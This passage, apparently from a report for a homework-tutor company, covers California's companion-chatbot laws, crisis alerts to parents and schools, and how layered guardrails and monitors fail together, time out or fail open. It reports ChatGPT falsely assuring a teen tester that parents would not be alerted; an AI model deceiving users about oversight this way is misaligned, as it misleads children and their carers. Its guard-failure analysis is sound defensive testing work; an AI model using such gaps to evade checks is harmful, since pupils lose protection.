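Some deployers also sign a no-retention agreement, under which the host doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. This protects pupils' privacy, and automatic filters can still run while the model answers. But unless the agreement makes an exception, the host can't compare this week's messages with last month's or have an employee read a flagged chat, so the deployer has to keep the history and do the monitoring itself.

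### What California requires

California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) prohibits an operator from letting such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

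In September 2026 the governor signed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It replaces the first law's rules for minors, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The table lists the duties to respond under both laws, following the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

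| Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|
| Any user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline |
| Operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Notify a linked parent and tell the child, unless that risks serious harm to the child; or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline |
| Operator has given that notice, or knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed | Notify a parent if it hasn't yet and if practicable; preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years; don't delete the account meanwhile |

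An operator can meet the second duty with a helpline button alone, so the law doesn't guarantee that any adult who knows the child will hear of the danger. It also doesn't require a person to review the flag. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many users got help. Unnecessary referrals would raise this count, for example if a chatbot attached a hotline to every question about ADHD.

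Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue. Blaming the model probably won't help an operator in court. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents in another suit against OpenAI cite a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously.

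The homework company would come under these laws only if it had users in California and its tutor counted as a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A tutor that remembers a pupil's worries and asks about them the next day might count, but one that forgets each chat and discusses only fractions probably doesn't. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that universities and colleges offer solely for education, but has no such exemption for schools.

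Businesses objected that the bill was overly prescriptive and would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from independent audits until 2032, but they still need the crisis protocol.

### Objections to telling someone

Pupils may write to a tutor as they would in a diary, and a review queue lets a stranger read what they wrote. The company can reduce the intrusion by giving a few named reviewers access to flagged conversations only, and by setting a date for deleting alerts that turned out to be harmless. Its contract should also forbid schools from using these alerts for discipline. Otherwise, schools could use a system that pupils accepted for emergencies to punish them for swearing about a teacher.

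Wrong alerts are harder to avoid. If a classifier raised 22 false alarms for every real case, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, finding one pupil at risk would take nearly two hours of staff time. That is still much better than sending 22 families a frightening message. A correct alert can also do harm. One character in Common Sense Media's test lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Adam's Law drops the duty to notify a parent where notifying them would endanger the child, but software is badly placed to judge that. The safeguarding lead is a better option for the homework company because they may know the family.

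Alerts to parents reach only families that set them up. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail to help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. An alert to the school, by contrast, covers every pupil whose school uses the product.

The objection with the least evidence on either side is that teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that sends no alerts. Common Sense Media's testers were playing roles, so their results can't show how real teenagers would react. But hiding the alerts is a poor way to keep teenagers' trust. In one test, ChatGPT assured a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though parental notifications were switched on for her account. A teenager who believed that and then learned that her mother had received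 an alert would have good reason never to confide in it again. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified.

The homework company could explain at sign-up who might read a worrying message, and have the tutor repeat the explanation when it sends an alert. For less serious remarks, the tutor could offer a helpline and let the pupil decide whether to use it. The company should check whether R1 and R2 labels become less common after the explanation appears. A fall wouldn't prove that pupils had become less willing to disclose problems, so the company would also need an anonymous survey asking whether they still felt able to tell the tutor that something was wrong.

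## Do several safeguards together give enough protection, and how can that be tested?

The homework company can combine several controls by choosing a well-trained model, putting its bans in the system prompt, and checking each message before the model receives it and each answer before the pupil does. OpenAI protects its own products in a similar way and calls the approach defense in depth. Every control sometimes fails, and a second one may catch what the first missed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that no single AI safety technique is reliable enough, so very high safety usually requires several.

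It is less clear how much each layer helps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much each one contributes.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the company has three checks, and they miss shares $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ of violations. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another any more likely, the share that gets past all three is

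$$m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3.$$

If three checks each miss 10% of violations, and do so independently, together they let through 0.1%, or one violation in 1,000. But if all three miss the same violations, 10% get through, which is no better than using one check.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of violations defeat all three checks, perhaps because pupils wrote them in slang that none of the checks can interpret. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other violations. If those remaining errors are independent, the share that gets through is

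$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

That is about 5%, fifty times the rate if the checks failed independently. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would barely change it. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered guardrails, states the general limit that a system can't miss a smaller share of violations than the share that defeats every layer at once. If the company wants to miss at most one violation in 1,000, it has to find and fix the shared blind spot, because making each check better at the easy cases won't be enough.

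False alarms add up instead of multiplying, because any one check can block a message. Three checks that each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable messages, independently, would together block

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%.$$

Shared errors would limit false alarms, because if all three checks flagged the same harmless messages, the total would stay at 1%. The company could also require two of the three checks to agree before blocking a message. If errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about 0.03% but let 2.8% of violations through instead of 0.1%.

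### Why checks miss the same messages

*SAGE* calls independence between layers "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, underlying models, policies or infrastructure fail together. The homework company could easily rely on the same underlying model twice, for example by using gpt-oss as the tutor and gpt-oss-safeguard, a retrained version of gpt-oss, as the check. Buying guard models from different suppliers might not help. *HaloGuard 1.0* is built on a Qwen model, so pairing it with Qwen3Guard would combine two products from the same model family.

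Checks can also share an unclear policy. If the company never decided how much Juliet's diary may reveal about her death, that gap will be in both the system prompt and the policy it gives the safeguard model. Similarly, two classifiers trained mostly on English may both miss a threat in Polish. Some kinds of text are hard for most classifiers. Of the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested, 14 did worst on models' written reasoning.

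Researchers have measured shared errors most often in panels of language models that judge the same text. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $r$, the panel is worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, although independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 on its main data and 2.9 on a safety dataset. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

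These panels vote, whereas in the homework product a single flag blocks an answer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested an arrangement closer to the company's, using checks on actions proposed by AI agents. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When one of the models was paired with a set of pattern-matching rules, only 1.3% got past both, close to the rate expected under independence.

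Combining different kinds of check therefore seems more promising than adding a second language model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) supports this. In one text-labelling task, when at least one of two language models got an item wrong, both did 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. A smaller model trained on labelled examples seemed to draw the boundaries between categories differently.

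A different kind of check isn't always independent, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and models that return a probability instead of text tended to make the same mistakes. Overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training could all contribute, but the data couldn't separate these causes. More capable models may not solve the problem either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that their errors were more similar. If the company upgraded both its tutor and its guard model, each might improve while their errors became more alike.

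### What layers added in measured systems

The most useful measurement for a chat product comes from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the research company Goodfire. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them without a system prompt. The researchers then applied Microsoft's content filter to the prompts, the answers or both, and people judged the results. All percentages below are shares of the 1,250 conversations.

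| What the filter checked | Harmful answer shown | Safe prompt blocked | Safe, relevant answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.68% | 0% | 94.00% |
| Prompt only | 1.28% | 3.28% | 47.84% |
| Answer only | 2.40% | 2.08% | 85.68% |
| Both | 0.96% | 5.20% | 45.84% |

Checking both cut harmful answers by about three-quarters. If the two checks had made independent errors, 0.83% of conversations, or about 10, would have ended in a harmful answer. The actual number was 12, so the errors may have been close to independent, although 12 cases are too few to be sure. This is encouraging because the same filter did both checks. A likely reason is that it examined two different texts, unlike a panel of judges that all examine the same one.

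The safeguards' combined false alarms were close to the sum of their separate false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic. Checking the prompts also roughly halved the share of useful answers. Many of the prompts were harmful, and the models usually gave a sensible refusal that addressed the request, which the prompt filter replaced with a stock message. In the homework product, the filter could replace a kind reply to a suicidal pupil in the same way.

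The benefit of a second check can be much smaller in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 messages from a live product. Checking only the answers blocked about 38 fewer safe messages than checking both messages and answers, and let through roughly two more harmful answers. The safe and harmful labels came from software because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the messages.

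One safeguard can also remove a protection that another provides. Hu and colleagues had a small model rewrite flagged answers instead of blocking them. This raised the share of useful answers to 95.04% without producing more harmful answers than blocking did. But some rewritten answers about self-harm left out the crisis helpline in the original. A harm score wouldn't detect this, because the new answers contained nothing forbidden.

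External checks add more when the underlying model is weak. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which answered 73.2% of 720 prompts labelled harmful. Adding an input check reduced this to 2.4% but raised refusals of safe prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. The check blocked the safe question "What is suicide?", for example.

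They then tried blocking only prompts with very high scores and checking the answers to borderline ones. This let pupils ask "What is suicide?" and cut refusals of safe prompts to 4.0%, but the model answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts. The answer check contributed little. Without it, the system would have answered 6.5% of harmful prompts and refused 1.6% of safe ones. The check blocked 13 answers, and one of the researchers read them and judged six harmless. It received each answer without the question, which may have made the answers harder to classify.

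### Testing the product that pupils use

A layer's own test score doesn't show how much it adds to a system. In Yang's study, extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the rest of the system would have stopped all the additional dangerous actions they caught anyway. The company therefore has to test its layers together.

A company should build test cases from its own policy, including some that break each rule and some harmless ones that use similar words. For example, it could pair "Tell me ways people end their lives" with "Tell me why Romeo and Juliet end their lives". Pairs like these are as useful for testing a product as for training a classifier. Someone who didn't write the policy should check the expected results, which may be wrong. When the HaloGuard team reviewed prompts that benchmarks labeled harmful but its classifier didn't flag, it concluded that most were mislabeled.

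Some cases should put the important message after 50 or 100 turns of ordinary homework. The test program has to hold that conversation with the tutor, because a normal user can't insert an invented history.

Test messages should go through the same app or web address as pupils' messages, using an ordinary pupil account with streaming set as it will be in schools. Messages sent straight to the inference server would skip the gateway. The program should record everything that appears on the screen, including text the product later removes. For messages from pupils at risk, a pass requires both a supportive reply and an alert that reaches the reviewer. The company should warn staff before it tests the alerts.

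It can then switch off one layer at a time in a private copy of the product and repeat the same cases. The table below shows what the results might look like, but **all its figures are invented**. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Layers switched on | Forbidden content shown, 300 cases | Acceptable request refused or blocked, 600 cases | Pupil at risk reached a reviewer, 100 cases |
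|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system prompt only | 36: 12% (8.8–16.2%) | 3: 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) | 0 |
| With input check | 21: 7% (4.6–10.5%) | 18: 3% (1.9–4.7%) | 92: 92% (85–96%) |
| With output check | 9: 3% (1.6–5.6%) | 12: 2% (1.1–3.5%) | 0 |
| With both checks | 6: 2% (0.9–4.3%) | 27: 4.5% (3.1–6.5%) | 92: 92% (85–96%) |

Removing the input check from the full system would expose pupils to forbidden content in three more cases, but 15 acceptable requests would no longer be blocked. In a school, where acceptable requests far outnumber forbidden ones, that looks like a good trade. But the input check is also the only layer that detects pupils at risk, so removing it would end all alerts. The company could keep the check for alerts but have it block no messages, or only those with very high scores. It should then run the test again, including the eight disclosures that never reached a reviewer.

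The table also shows why the order of testing matters. Adding the input check to the bare model prevents 15 failures, but adding it after the output check prevents only three. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) added guards to a research assistant one stage at a time. The input guard raised its defence score from 32% to 45%, and all the later stages together raised it to 54%. Because the input guard was added first, its gain includes any requests that a later guard would also have stopped. Removing each layer in turn from the complete system is a better test of whether the company still needs it.

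The company can test the system prompt in the same way by deleting its bans but keeping the description of the tutor's job. It can't switch off the model's safety training, but it can run the same cases on another model.

### How many cases are enough

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible:

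$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even with no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. On one set of 129 dangerous actions, Yang's rules caught every action that any of the models missed, but by this formula the true rate at which the rules and a given model both miss an action could still be about 2%.

The trials also have to be reasonably independent, because ten requests reworded 30 times each give much less information than 300 different requests. The company should report results separately for each rule, since a low overall rate could hide repeated failures on self-harm. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, the results don't measure how often pupils see forbidden content in ordinary use.

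If a new version of the product raised the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the company would need to test each version on about 1,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It can use fewer by giving both versions the same cases and examining those whose result changed.

### Testing again after every change

The company should repeat the test, a practice software developers call regression testing, whenever it changes the model, system prompt, quantization, chat template or filter settings, since any of these can alter how the tutor behaves. A new filter needs particular attention because it will flag different answers. Hu and colleagues advise collecting the answers it flags, labelling them independently and repeating the whole evaluation. If the product rewrites flagged answers, its rewriting instructions may also need to change.

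The model can change without the company's involvement. Yang requested one model through a general name, and the provider supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a response field naming the model that produced it. The company should log that field for the tutor and for every check, trigger an alert when it changes, and also run the test on a regular schedule.

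A fixed test becomes less informative as the company adjusts the product to pass it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that some gains from tuning their thresholds didn't consistently appear on prompts they hadn't used for tuning. The company should keep a set of cases that it never uses for tuning, and add new ones from complaints and real failures.

### What public benchmarks can show

A company without time to write hundreds of test cases may hope that someone else has already tested its system. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, runs one of the best-known safety tests, AILuminate. According to MLCommons, it covers 12 kinds of hazard and uses 12,000 prompts in each language, which are kept private so that developers can't train their models on them. Software checks the responses against MLCommons' standard, and the grade depends on how the number of violations compares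 with a reference system's.

AILuminate has graded some models both with and without external moderation. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which covers models from 2024, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each got "Fair" on their own and "Good" with output moderation. But "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times as many violations as the reference system, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, so the moderation could have removed anywhere from a few per cent of the violations to more than four-fifths.

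MLCommons tells readers to use the grade for the configuration they run. A grade for a bare model doesn't cover the homework company's prompt and filters, and a grade for a vendor's complete system may cover filters that the company doesn't have. MLCommons also warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that every model tested on AILuminate became less safe under adversarial prompts.

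The benchmark doesn't test the company's policy either. Each prompt gets a single reply, so long conversations aren't tested. The grade counts only violations, so a system that refused every question about contraception could still score very well, and alerting an adult earns no credit. The company can use AILuminate to rule out a poor model before it starts, but it still has to test the finished product itself.

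### When a check fails to respond

Even an accurate check provides no protection if the gateway doesn't get a usable result. The guard model may crash, take too long or return text that the gateway can't interpret. The gateway must then either let the content through (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Failing open keeps the tutor working, but pupils and staff may not notice that the checks have stopped.

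These failures can be common. A gateway that waits only two seconds for each check might let nearly every message through unchecked if the guard model runs at the speeds Traefik estimates without a suitable graphics processor. Long conversations take longer to process, so the gateway could skip checks most often in the conversations where the tutor behaves less reliably.

One failure can disable several layers at once. Suppose the input and output checks each miss 10% of violations independently, so 1% get past both. If both checks run on one guard server that is down 0.5% of the time, about three and a half hours a month, and the gateway lets traffic through unchecked during outages, the share of violations getting through rises to about 1.5%. A second server would help only if the same fault didn't stop both.

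For the homework product, answers should fail closed. If the output check doesn't respond, the gateway can try once more and, if that fails, show a short message saying that the tutor is unavailable. That message should include Samaritans' details, because the pupil may have just disclosed something serious. The input check needs a different rule, since withholding a pupil's message doesn't get her any help. The gateway should put the unchecked message in a queue, check it as soon as the guard model recovers, and call a reviewer if the queue doesn't clear within a few minutes.

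The company should also test this behaviour by stopping the guard server, slowing it down and making it return nonsense, then recording what a pupil would see and whether anyone receives an alarm. It should count each missing result as a failure to check, never as a "safe" label. Hu and colleagues did something similar in their evaluation, counting a missing harm label as harmful so that a broken grader couldn't make the system look safer.
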